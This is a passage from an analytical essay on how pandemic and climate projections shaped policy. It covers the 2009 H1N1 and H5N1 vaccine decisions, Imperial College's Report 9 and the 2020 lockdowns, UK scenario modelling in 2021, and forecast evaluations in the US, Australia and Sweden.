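In April 2009 another flu virus from pigs, a strain of H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States. Within weeks it was spreading between people in many countries, so governments did not have to guess whether it could, but its severity was still unclear. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009) described a trade-off between the small but nearly certain harm of acting and a threat of unknown size, which Sencer would have recognised. That September Neuzil (2009) opened a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial with a passage from the 1978 report about how little anyone could predict about flu.

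In 2009, unlike in 1976, American officials decided separately whether to produce a swine flu vaccine and whether to use it. In May they ordered bulk vaccine and clinical trials but left the decision to vaccinate until later. In August the president's science advisers published a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 deaths, which many news reports treated as a forecast. The pandemic killed roughly 12,500 Americans. Vaccinations began in October and reached about 80 million people. Researchers later found one to three extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million vaccinations, compared with about ten in 1976.

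Most of the vaccine still arrived after infections had peaked in late October. The delay occurred because the virus grew poorly in eggs, not because decisions were made in stages, since the manufacturers had been at work since the spring. But it shows that Sencer was right to worry about speed.

Some European governments had contracts that obliged them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic, even though WHO's criteria depended on how widely a virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. CDC has since adopted a scoring system that rates how likely a new flu virus is to cause a pandemic separately from the probable impact, two questions that Mathews conflated in 1976.

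Policy on H5N1 bird flu has been closer to Alexander's approach. The US government has stockpiled ingredients for H5N1 vaccines since the 2000s. After the virus spread to dairy cattle in 2024, the government paid for about 4.8 million finished doses but did not start vaccinating the public. From the start of 2024 to the spring of 2025, the United States recorded 70 human cases and one death, with no known spread between people. Finland offered vaccine to those at most risk, including workers exposed to infected animals.

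A few million doses would cover only a small share of a country of 340 million people, so this approach depends on making more very quickly. Manufacturers can make mRNA vaccines faster because the process doesn't use eggs, but in May 2025 the US government cancelled its contract with Moderna for an mRNA pandemic flu vaccine. The cancellation saved money but made waiting riskier. In the 1976 calculation, buying vaccine and holding it was the best choice only if the country could respond fast enough to keep most of the benefit.

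## The Imperial College projections and the first COVID-19 lockdowns

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published a report projecting that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about the virus, a scenario the team considered unlikely. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home, though ministers had largely changed course before the report came out. By the end of the month President Donald Trump was quoting the American figure to defend his own restrictions.

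### Inside the simulation

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a mechanistic model first built to plan for pandemic flu. Its simulated population matches census data on ages, households and where people live. Each simulated person belongs to a household, and many also attend a school or workplace. Infected people pass on the virus in these places or through chance contacts elsewhere. About a third of infections occur at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community.

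The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Epidemiologists write R₀ for its value at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune. The team assumed an R₀ of 2.4, based on the early growth of the outbreak in Wuhan, and an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. With an R of 2.4, 100 infected people infect 240 others, who infect 576. If R is 0.8, 100 people infect 80, who infect 64, and the epidemic shrinks. To bring R from 2.4 to below 1, a country has to prevent more than 58% of infections (1 − 1/2.4).

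The *infection fatality ratio* is the share of infected people who die. Using Chinese data, the team estimated it at 0.9% for Great Britain, with a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4%. They also assumed that 4.4% of infected people would go to hospital and that 30% of those would need intensive care.

In the simulation with no response, the virus infected 81% of the population. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so a fatality ratio of 0.9% gives about 474,000 deaths (65 million × 0.81 × 0.009). The published figure is 8% higher. Rounding could explain most of the difference, since a ratio just under 0.95% rounds to 0.9% and would give almost 500,000 deaths. The same calculation for 330 million Americans gives 2.4 million, slightly above the published 2.2 million because Americans are younger on average.

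The headline projection therefore depended little on the detailed simulation, which mattered mainly for comparing measures such as closing schools. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told the UK's public inquiry that a much simpler model later gave almost identical results (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023).

The 81% is more open to dispute than the multiplication. The people who are most susceptible or have the most contacts tend to catch a virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly among the rest. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that the models behind British policy left out most of this variation. They give a formula for x, the share of people eventually infected:

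x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1)R₀x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

Here λ measures how much people vary, and a value close to 1 means that they are nearly all alike. Wood and colleagues put the variation in the official models at about λ = 1.2. With an R₀ of 2.4, 80% of people would be infected, which is very close to Imperial's result. They also cite an estimate of λ = 2.9 for England and Scotland, which would reduce the share infected to 44%. At the same fatality ratio, deaths would fall from 510,000 to about 280,000. This is a serious criticism of the headline figure, but an epidemic of that size would still have been far more than British hospitals could handle.

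### Mitigation and suppression

The report compared two strategies. *Mitigation* slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, so the virus keeps spreading until enough people are immune. *Suppression* brings R below 1 and holds it there until a vaccine arrives, which the team thought could take 18 months or more.

| Strategy for Great Britain (R₀ of 2.4) | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care beds |
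|---|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: sick people isolate, their households quarantine and over-70s keep their distance, for three to four months | About 250,000 | About 60,000 |
| Suppression: everyone keeps their distance, sick people isolate, households quarantine, schools and universities close | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | 1,200 to 4,900 |

Great Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive care beds in an emergency. Mitigation was projected to cut peak demand by two-thirds, but 60,000 patients would still have needed beds at the peak, 12 times the number available. The report's statement that demand would exceed capacity at least eightfold was based on the assumption that fewer patients would need intensive care. In the United States, 1.1 to 1.2 million people would still have died under mitigation.

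The range for suppression comes from varying the threshold for starting restrictions. In the model, distancing and school closures began when weekly intensive care admissions for COVID-19 reached a set level, and stopped when admissions fell to a quarter of that level. The model projected 8,700 deaths with a threshold of 60 patients and 39,000 with a threshold of 400. Distancing was in force for 78% of the two years with the lower threshold, compared with 71% with the higher one.

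The report described the no-response case as unlikely and said people would be expected to change their behaviour even without orders. It called the economic costs enormous but did not weigh them before concluding that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". In terms of the cost-loss rule, the team estimated the loss in detail but recommended acting without weighing the cost. They reasoned that no government would let its hospitals be overwhelmed many times over. This is plausible, but it is a political judgement that the model could not produce.

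### What changed in London

British officials had seen projections like these for weeks. On 25 February the Imperial team showed the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's expert panel, that aggressive measures might bring R below 1. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, replied that this could push the epidemic into the winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks SAGE mostly asked for ways to flatten a single peak. On 3 March it considered modelling from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, whose teams had worked independently and reached similar results. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues later published the London School's work in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (2020). According to a summary paper at the meeting, demand for beds in a reasonable worst case would greatly exceed supply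 however well mitigation worked.

Ferguson felt that officials were treating these projections as unlikely. At SAGE on 10 March, he asked the prime minister's staff whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. But the same day he wrote to one of them that "the cure" could be worse than the disease. He did not strongly advise suppression before 13 March, partly because he doubted that a country could keep up such measures until a vaccine arrived.

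By then the policy of containing the virus by tracing travellers and their contacts had failed. According to Pym, the BBC's health editor, the inquiry found that SAGE's experts did not know how widely the virus was spreading, so they had not advised a change. It also found that Whitty had been reluctant for Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, and judged his reluctance a mistake.

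At SAGE on 13 March, Ferguson asked the representatives of NHS England whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios. They said no, which was the first time Ferguson had heard them say so at a SAGE meeting. The next day, Imperial prepared slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and Ferguson believes that senior ministers saw them on 15 March. He thinks the government had already made its basic decision by the time the team published *Report 9* at 5pm on 16 March.

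Publication therefore cannot have caused the switch to suppression, though the same projections, in the slides, probably helped. Other evidence was pushing ministers the same way:

- The first systematic data from hospitals showed that the epidemic was further advanced than anyone had thought.
- Reports from Italy and British hospitals had led planners to double their estimate of how many patients would need intensive care.
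- Italy had locked down on 9 March and Spain on 14 March, as *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* recounts.

Without Imperial's projections, the London School's model and the hospital figures would probably have forced the same decision, perhaps a few days later. Infections were doubling about every four days, so even that delay would have led to many more infections and deaths.

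On 16 March the government asked people to avoid social contact and asked whole households to stay at home if one member had symptoms. Two days later it announced school closures. On 23 March SAGE concluded that the epidemic was growing faster than expected, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a mandatory lockdown that evening. *Report 9* had not modelled a stay-at-home order. Its strictest policy cut social contacts by 75% and workplace contacts by 25%, which Ferguson considers closer to what Johnson announced between 16 and 20 March. So the final step to lockdown depended more on the latest hospital data than on the report.

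### What changed in Washington

Also on 16 March, Trump announced federal guidelines, asking Americans to work from home and avoid groups of more than ten for 15 days. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, told reporters that new information had come from a model developed in Britain. But the guidelines were voluntary, and state and local officials issued the orders to stay at home. Six counties around San Francisco issued theirs the same day, and California followed on 19 March.

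On 24 March Trump said he hoped to reopen the country by Easter, 12 April. Five days later he extended the guidelines to the end of April, saying that 2.2 million people could have died if the country had done nothing. On 31 March his advisers presented projections of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths with the measures in place and 1.5 to 2.2 million without them. The advisers had also used a model from the University of Washington. Trump had also spoken of the scenes at a hospital in Queens, the part of New York where he grew up.

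Imperial's projection of 2.2 million US deaths assumed no action against the virus, so it was a poor guide to the decision Trump faced on 29 March. Many states had already closed schools and businesses, and Trump was choosing between another month of guidelines and an earlier reopening. The relevant figure was the difference in deaths between those two choices. The projection made the case for extending the guidelines easy to explain, but it greatly exaggerated how many lives one more month would save.

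### The outcome and the nearest scenario

Nobody can test the projection of 510,000 deaths against events, because it assumed no response and Britain did respond. The scenario closest to what the government did is full suppression with the latest trigger, 400 intensive care patients in a week. The report projected 39,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years for that scenario, or 48,000 if R₀ was 2.6. England alone had about 48,000 deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, so the projection for the closest scenario was too low.

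Ferguson attributes the gap mainly to timing. Hospitals had already passed the latest trigger in the scenarios by 22 March, before the lockdown began, so suppression started later than in any of them. The virus also spread faster than the team had assumed. Ferguson later estimated R₀ at 2.8 to 3, and at 3 a country has to prevent 67% of infections, rather than the 58% under the team's original assumption.

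The report's fatality ratio was close to later estimates of about 1% for the first wave. But the report overestimated peak demand for intensive care, because only about 3% of infected people went to hospital, patients spent less time in intensive care than doctors had expected, and many people died at home or in care homes. Mitigation would still have failed with these corrections. Ferguson notes that the projected deaths and hospital admissions are proportional to the assumed severity, and that hospitals would have been overwhelmed even at a fatality ratio of 0.3%.

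Sweden closed some schools and restricted gatherings but never ordered people to stay at home. Wood and colleagues point out that a follow-up report from Imperial projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths there if the whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown. Fewer than 6,000 people died. The projection assumed a certain reduction in contacts, and Swedes may have reduced theirs further. But a government that used the figure to predict deaths without a lockdown would have overestimated them by a factor of about six.

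*Report 9* also left out voluntary changes in behaviour, because nobody had a validated model of them. Ferguson warns against relying too much on voluntary changes and cites Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020. Excess deaths there in November and December came to about 0.25% of the population, equivalent to almost 170,000 deaths in the UK. Bulgaria's population is older and less healthy than Sweden's, but the contrast shows how widely the results of voluntary caution can vary.

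### How much the lockdowns achieved

The best-known estimate of what the measures achieved also came from Imperial. Seth Flaxman and colleagues used deaths in 11 European countries to estimate how many people had caught the virus by 4 May 2020. Wighton's news release for the college, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, reports that they then compared actual deaths with the number their model predicted without any measures, and found a difference of 3.1 million. *The coronavirus response*, an article critical of the Imperial models, reports that the Belgian state cited the study in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

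The measures probably prevented far fewer than the estimated 3.1 million deaths. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 12 to 15 million people, or 3.2% to 4% of the population, had been infected, which implies that the 11 countries had about 375 million inhabitants. The 3.1 million deaths would be 0.83% of that population. With a fatality ratio near 1%, that many people could have died by early May only if the virus had infected most of the population. The estimate therefore assumes that nobody would have changed their behaviour as deaths mounted, which *Report 9* had called unlikely.

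The study also attributed most of the fall in R to lockdown. But its model allowed R to change only on the dates when governments introduced measures, and it assumed that each measure other than lockdown had the same effect in every country. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, removed most of these assumptions. Wood used daily deaths and the known spread of times from infection to death, which average nearly four weeks, to work out when the people who died had probably caught the virus. Wood found that fatal infections in the UK were already falling before the first full day of lockdown on 24 March, and that in Sweden they started to fall only a day or two later. When Wood refitted Flaxman's model to let R change smoothly over time, it gave the same result for the UK.

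This evidence is fairly strong for England. In a large antibody survey, people who had been infected reported when their symptoms began, and their answers also suggest a peak before the lockdown. Wood tested the method on artificial data in which infections rose until lockdown and then collapsed, and found that it placed the peak two to three days before lockdown instead of one day before. A modified version of the method was meant to correct this small bias. The evidence is less clear for other countries. Wood and colleagues later studied ten places, including England and Scotland, and found that infections usually peaked before lockdown, but that R was clearly below 1 by then only in England, Italy and the Netherlands.

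Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, raised a different objection to Flaxman's model, which was that R falls automatically as the virus runs out of people to infect. This is true, but if only about 4% of people had caught the virus by May, this effect can explain very little of the fall in R.

A lockdown that began just after infections peaked could still have prevented most of the infections that would have followed, so Wood's result does not prove that lockdown was useless. Wood says that lockdown can only have lowered R further, and how far R falls matters even after the peak. If R stays at 0.9, every 100 current infections lead to another 900 before the epidemic dies out (90 + 81 + 73 and so on). At 0.65, the middle of Ferguson's estimated range for the first lockdown, they lead to fewer than 200.

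The result also fits *Report 9* better than its critics usually acknowledge. If infections were falling by 24 March, the most likely reasons are the advice of 16 March, the closures that followed, and people's own caution. The strictest policy in the report consisted of much the same measures and did not include a stay-at-home order. It is hard to separate the effects of the government's advice and fear, because the advice and the news from Italy reached people at the same time. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* (Stokes, Turner and colleagues, 2022) compared 130 countries because the separate effects of different measures on deaths were still not well established.

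Johnson could not have known on 23 March that infections were falling, because the deaths that later showed the decline had not yet happened. In February and March SAGE had several models of the epidemic but no direct measurement of how many people had the virus. A survey could have detected the decline. Wood and colleagues note that by 20 March the UK could process more than 6,000 tests a day, enough to test a random sample of the population, yet the first such survey did not begin until 25 April.

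Wood and colleagues also try to estimate the cost that *Report 9* left out. They suppose that the measures saved up to 300,000 people, who would otherwise have lost an average of ten years of life each, or 3 million years in total. They put extra borrowing and lost output at £1 trillion, which is about £330,000 per year of life saved. The health service normally pays no more than about £30,000 for a drug that adds a year of life. Much of the economic damage would have happened anyway, as frightened people stayed at home and trade collapsed, but even if the measures caused only a third of it, the cost would be £110,000 per year of life. The calculation covers the whole pandemic, so it can't show that the first lockdown was a mistake, but it shows that somebody should have been making this estimate in March 2020.

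### The inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

On 20 November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), its findings on the government's decisions. It rejected the argument that the lockdown was wrong and concluded that it should have come a week earlier. England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths up to 1 July 2020, according to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The inquiry also thought that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced restrictions sooner.

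The figure comes from another Imperial study, by Edward Knock and colleagues, which estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths by 48%. A large effect is plausible because, if infections double every four days, they multiply by about 3.4 in a week, so starting the same measures a week earlier could have reduced the first wave by as much as 70%. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate study, estimated that starting earlier would have avoided about 34,000 deaths. But in Knock's model, infections rose until the eve of lockdown. When Wood and a colleague rebuilt it with more flexible assumptions, the rebuilt model showed infections already falling by then.

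In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry about its executive summary, which said that "modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" by 48%. The regulator objected that a model cannot establish this, because its results depend on assumptions. It also confirmed with Ferguson that the study had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas the summary described a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March.

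Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" had been "too definitive" and that the main report used more careful language. He maintained that the inquiry had based its conclusion on all of its evidence, not on one model, and that the point about voluntary measures did not change that conclusion.

Connah is probably right about the conclusion. Infections were growing quickly in mid-March even on Wood's account, so a lockdown on 16 March would almost certainly have saved many lives. But the voluntary measures matter more for the 23,000 figure than the choice of verb does. In the model, people begin keeping their distance on 9 March, a week before the 16 March lockdown, so there are fewer infections by the time it starts. Moving only the lockdown would have saved fewer people, and the inquiry has not published an estimate of how many.

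## COVID-19 scenarios and short-term forecasts after the first wave

Epidemiologists kept modelling COVID-19 for governments long after the lockdowns of spring 2020. In Britain they mostly produced scenarios. Twice in 2021 the government followed one of the policies they had modelled, so their projections can be compared with what happened. No such comparison was possible for the 510,000 deaths projected in *Report 9*. Teams in several countries also forecast cases and deaths a few weeks ahead, and could check their forecasts within a month.

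### Lifting restrictions in July 2021

England was due to end its remaining legal limits on social contact on 19 July 2021, while the Delta variant was spreading. SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of the expert panel SAGE, used four models to project hospital admissions if R rose that day to 1.1, 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* (Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, 2024) gives the resulting range as 100 to 10,000 admissions a day; actual admissions peaked at about 1,000 a day.

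A hospital planner could do little with that range. If patients stay nine days on average, it corresponds to anything from 900 to 90,000 occupied beds. The range was so wide because small differences in assumptions had large effects. According to SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), if a vaccine prevents 94% of hospital admissions instead of 98%, three times as many vaccinated people end up in hospital. The projections also depended on how quickly people would return to normal life, which nobody knew. The University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity Step 4.2* (2021) projected a peak of 668 admissions a day if people gave up their precautions slowly and 2,490 if they did so abruptly.

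Streicher and colleagues also found that SPI-M-O had been too confident about the near future, since admissions were above the top of its range until around the end of July. They are less fair when they cite a fall in reported cases, from about 45,000 a day in mid-July to about 30,000, against its statement that the prevalence of infection would "almost certainly" remain extremely high all summer. Prevalence is the share of people infected at a given time, and the Office for National Statistics put it at about one in 75 in England for most of August. Neil Ferguson made a clearer mistake by saying on television that 100,000 cases a day were "almost inevitable".

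SPI-M-O's most useful advice applied whichever scenario was right. People reach hospital some time after infection, so if infections are growing, admissions will roughly double after any decision to intervene. SPI-M-O therefore advised carrying out contingency plans when admissions reached half the level that hospitals could not sustain. Expert advice from the same month, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, recommended setting such trigger levels beforehand.

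Ministers had already delayed the change by four weeks to vaccinate more people, and they went ahead on 19 July. They had good reasons for that date whichever scenario turned out to be right. Schools were about to close for the summer, which would slow the virus, and people who avoided infection in the summer could catch the virus in winter, when hospitals are busiest.

### Omicron in December 2021

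By mid-December, infections with the new Omicron variant were doubling about every two days. England was under "Plan B", which meant masks in many indoor places, working from home where possible, and proof of vaccination or a negative test at large venues. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) set out what could happen if the government did nothing more.

| Daily figures for England | SPI-M-O's range | What happened |
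|---|---|---|
| Admissions by the end of December | 1,000 to 2,000 | Near the top of the range |
| Peak admissions under Plan B | 3,000 to 10,000 | About 2,000 |
| Peak deaths under Plan B | 600 to 6,000 | 202 |

The forecast for the end of December, which mostly covered people who already had the virus, was good. The figures for the peak were scenarios, and SPI-M-O labelled them "not forecasts or predictions". Streicher and colleagues argue that they became forecasts once the government kept to Plan B.

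Keeping to Plan B met only one of the scenario's assumptions. The models also assumed that people would not become more careful on their own. Ministers could choose only the policy, so to decide whether Plan B was enough, they needed the most likely values for the other assumptions, which the table did not provide.

### A simpler forecast from South Africa

The Omicron wave in Gauteng, the South African province that includes Johannesburg, had already peaked with relatively few deaths. On 19 December, Streicher posted a calculation on Twitter that scaled Gauteng's peak in confirmed deaths to the UK. Streicher multiplied the result by 2.4, mainly because Gauteng's confirmed count missed about half of its COVID-19 deaths. This gave a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the UK, or about 295 for England. That estimate was 46% too high, while SPI-M-O's lowest figure was almost three times the actual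 figure.

Streicher and colleagues also saw a warning sign in SPI-M-O's own numbers. Deaths in England had been 43% of hospital admissions in the first wave, 32% in the Alpha wave and 16% in the Delta wave, but SPI-M-O's figures of 6,000 deaths and 10,000 admissions imply 60%. The comparison is not quite fair, because SPI-M-O had said that the figures in its table did not all come from the same scenario. But even its lowest figures, 600 deaths and 3,000 admissions, imply 20%, twice the 10% that occurred. That is also higher than in the Delta wave, although vaccination and past infection had been pushing the ratio down.

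The South African data were hard to interpret at the time. South Africans are much younger than Britons on average, and an expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new SPI-M-O consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) said that reports of milder illness there did not apply directly to Britain. Many people also posted predictions about Omicron that month, so it is easy to find a good one afterwards, and Streicher and colleagues chose their own prediction. Still, only South Africa had complete data on an Omicron wave. SPI-M-O could have adjusted the South African data for age and published the result beside its own models.

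After its early forecasts failed, the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium stopped publishing projections during the second wave and developed indicators to monitor the epidemic. From the third wave, it combined mechanistic models for the longer term with simple trend models for the next few weeks, and compared the two. Streicher and colleagues credit this approach for the consortium's success during the Omicron wave, when South Africa kept its restrictions unchanged.

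### The modellers' reply

Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, defend the difficulty of the task. Both worked on Warwick's projections. They show that in a simple epidemic model

peak daily admissions = μ × S₀ × f(r, ρ)

Here μ is the share of infected people who need hospital care, S₀ is the share of the population that can catch the virus, r is the early growth rate, ρ is how long people are infectious, and f is a function of r and ρ. Early case counts give a good estimate of r but not of S₀ or μ. If S₀ and μ are both half what the modellers assume, the peak is a quarter as high.

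But lower severity does not fully explain the error. Warwick also modelled an Omicron variant only 20% as severe as Delta, and SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) reported that admissions would still peak at 3,000 to 9,000 a day without further measures. With severity at 50% of Delta's, Warwick's model came close to the real peak only when it included a strict short lockdown. Keeling and Dyson conclude that an accurate projection depended largely on correct assumptions about behaviour, and that people became much more cautious in December.

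That is plausible, since many people cancelled parties and stayed at home before Christmas. But the model's estimate of caution comes from the epidemic data, so errors elsewhere in the model can look like caution. If people did become more cautious, alarming projections may have been part of the reason, which would make the forecast partly self-defeating.

Modellers say that the government wanted to know about bad cases. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team often used cautious assumptions because ministers wanted to be confident that easing restrictions would not overwhelm hospitals. The team found that admissions up to September 2021 generally fell within its 95% ranges, although some of those ranges were wide. In December 2021 Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told a journalist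 on Twitter that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations where they had to decide something.

Bad scenarios help test whether hospitals can cope, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to impose restrictions. Under the cost-loss rule, that decision depends on how likely the bad scenario is, so mild scenarios matter too. SPI-M-O's chairs wrote on 19 December that the possible outcomes "cannot be given prior probabilities", so ministers had to supply their own.

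### The decision not to tighten

Independent SAGE's *Emergency Statement On Omicron* (2021), from a group of scientists outside the government, warned that infections could increase 32-fold by Christmas. On 20 December the cabinet discussed new restrictions but decided to wait for more data. The government sped up booster vaccinations but never went beyond Plan B. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, told The Spectator in 2022 that ministers had come close to another lockdown and that he had argued against it. The projections may therefore have come close to changing the policy.

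The case for holding back on restrictions was stronger than the headline figures implied. In SPI-M-O's models, a short lockdown reduced total admissions by only a little over 10%, because many people caught the virus after the lockdown ended. Its main benefit was to spread out admissions and give people more time to get boosters. But waiting was dangerous because infections that double every two days grow elevenfold in a week. Restrictions that began when hospitals were filling up would have come too late.

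SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021* (2021) mentions early estimates of Omicron's severity from South Africa, Scotland and England but says that precise estimates were still extremely difficult to make. The next day SAGE saw a South African estimate that Omicron carried 20% of Delta's risk of hospital admission, and an Imperial estimate, from UK data, that it carried 65% to 89%.

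The cabinet therefore took a risk on 20 December with some evidence to support it, but ministers published no estimate of how likely it was to succeed. They were partly lucky that the news improved so soon. Tighter restrictions might not have achieved much anyway. Scotland and Wales limited events and closed nightclubs after Christmas, and infections there peaked at about one person in 20, compared with one in 15 in England.

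### The curve used by the White House

Simple trend models can fail badly too. In spring 2020, White House advisers used a model from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). The IHME model fitted a bell-shaped curve to deaths rather than simulating infection, and it used places such as Wuhan, where deaths had already peaked, to estimate when American deaths would peak. Like Hubbert's oil curve, a bell curve falls as quickly as it rises, but American deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen.

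In early April IHME forecast about 60,000 US deaths by 4 August, and President Trump began quoting similar numbers. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April. In May IHME added a model of transmission and raised its forecast to about 134,000. The actual toll by 4 August was around 156,000. The low forecast made reopening look safer, although Trump had wanted to reopen before it appeared.

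Streicher and colleagues cite criticism of IHME as an example of modellers attacking trend-based methods. The critics were right in this case, because Wuhan had imposed a far stricter lockdown than any American state and so was a poor guide to what would happen there. Gauteng was a useful guide to England because the variant was the same and the calculation allowed for missing deaths.

### Forecast hubs

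From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of cases and deaths from dozens of teams each week in a common format. The forecasts covered the next few weeks and gave probabilities for different outcomes. The hub combined the teams' forecasts into a single one, called an ensemble, and later scored both the ensemble and the individual forecasts against a baseline forecast of no change.

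Combining models cancels out errors in opposite directions but not a mistake the models all share, such as leaving out a new variant. Suppose there turn out to be 1,000 cases, and three models forecast 700, 1,100 and 1,500. They miss by 300 on average, but their average forecast, 1,100, misses by 100. If they instead forecast 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600, they miss by 400 on average, and so does their average forecast.

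In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated the hub's forecasts of deaths. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, and two-thirds of the 27 individual models beat the baseline. Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

Case forecasts did much worse than death forecasts. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, found that about two-thirds of models failed to beat the no-change baseline. The typical error was just under 25% one week ahead and about 50% four weeks ahead. Deaths are easier to forecast because cases rise a few weeks before deaths do, while cases can change direction when behaviour changes or a new variant spreads.

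The comparison is somewhat harsh. It leaves out the probabilities that teams attached to their forecasts, and percentage errors are larger for overestimates than for equivalent underestimates. If 1,000 cases occur, forecasting double that number gives an error of 100%, while forecasting half gives 50%. Teams also covered different periods, and the model with the lowest error, 5%, stopped after the second wave. But the baseline missed by 48% on average at four weeks, so a model that could not beat it was of little use for planning.

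### Australia's weekly forecasts

Australian forecasters worked much more closely with officials. From July 2020, a small consortium gave the government weekly forecasts of daily cases in each state and territory for the next four weeks. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates about 100,000 of these predictions. The ensemble weighted each team's forecast equally, and on days with at least one case it was the best or second-best forecast about two-thirds of the time. The evaluation compares the ensemble only with its members, so it does not show how often the ensemble beat a forecast of no change.

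The forecasts informed specific decisions. In September 2020 the state of Victoria announced that it would ease restrictions when the 14-day case average fell below set levels. The consortium then reported the probability of reaching each level by each date.

In June 2022, one forecasting group predicted that COVID-19 cases would keep falling. It then received genetic data showing that a new variant, BA.5, was spreading faster than the others. When the group added this data to its mechanistic models, they predicted a rise, even though reported cases were still falling. Cases soon rose and peaked in July. A model that only extended the downward trend would not have predicted the rise.

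The ensemble did worst in the first Omicron wave, which peaked one to two weeks earlier than predicted. Its prediction that the wave would decline within weeks was still useful to officials dealing with staff shortages and disrupted food supplies.

Each forecast assumed that policy would not change. When a government responded with a new policy and cases then differed from the forecast in a way the policy would explain, the consortium counted this as a success. That is sensible for forecasts meant to prompt action, but the forecasters were judging their own work, and it is easy to meet a test that only requires results to be consistent with the policy. The test would have been stricter if they had stated the policy's expected effect before the results came in.

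### Sweden's scenarios

Sweden's public health agency published up to three scenarios at a time, usually every two months. In *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic* (2025), Darabi, Galanis and colleagues, some of whom work for the agency, scored 27 of these scenarios on the timing of the peak, total cases, and the speed of the rise and fall. Nine resembled what happened, and seven of the 11 rounds included at least one of those nine. The mildest scenario matched in five of 11 rounds, and the most severe in one of six.

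The researchers set the threshold for a match partly by eye, and a stricter threshold would have produced fewer matches. Officials also could not have known in advance which scenario to trust. However, after the Delta variant made one round of scenarios inaccurate in 2021, the agency published new ones within a month.

### What policymakers could use

*Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 143 people from 46 countries and interviews with 13. Forecasts had the most impact when they showed whether a policy threshold had been crossed, helping with a yes-or-no decision such as whether to order more tests. Policymakers also liked to compare scenarios for different policies and to question the modellers directly. An Icelandic official said that decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be twice as bad, half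 as bad or about the same.

In high-income countries, 18 of 25 respondents said an explicit statement of uncertainty gave them confidence in a forecast, compared with 3 of 13 in low-income countries. These groups are small, and the survey probably over-represents people who already knew modellers. It also included few politicians.

Their preference for thresholds fits the cost-loss rule, but someone has to set the threshold. In July 2021, SPI-M-O advised ministers to act when admissions reached half the level that hospitals could not sustain, but added that it did not know what that level was.

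## Climate projections, temperature limits and carbon budgets

In December 2015 nearly 200 governments agreed in Paris to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They relied on climate models, which have predicted the planet's response to greenhouse gases fairly well since the 1970s, and on scenarios of future emissions, which have been much less reliable. By 2025 human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.37°C. At the current rate, warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030.

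### The record of past projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 global temperature projections made between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with observations within the margin of error, four overestimated the warming, and three underestimated it.

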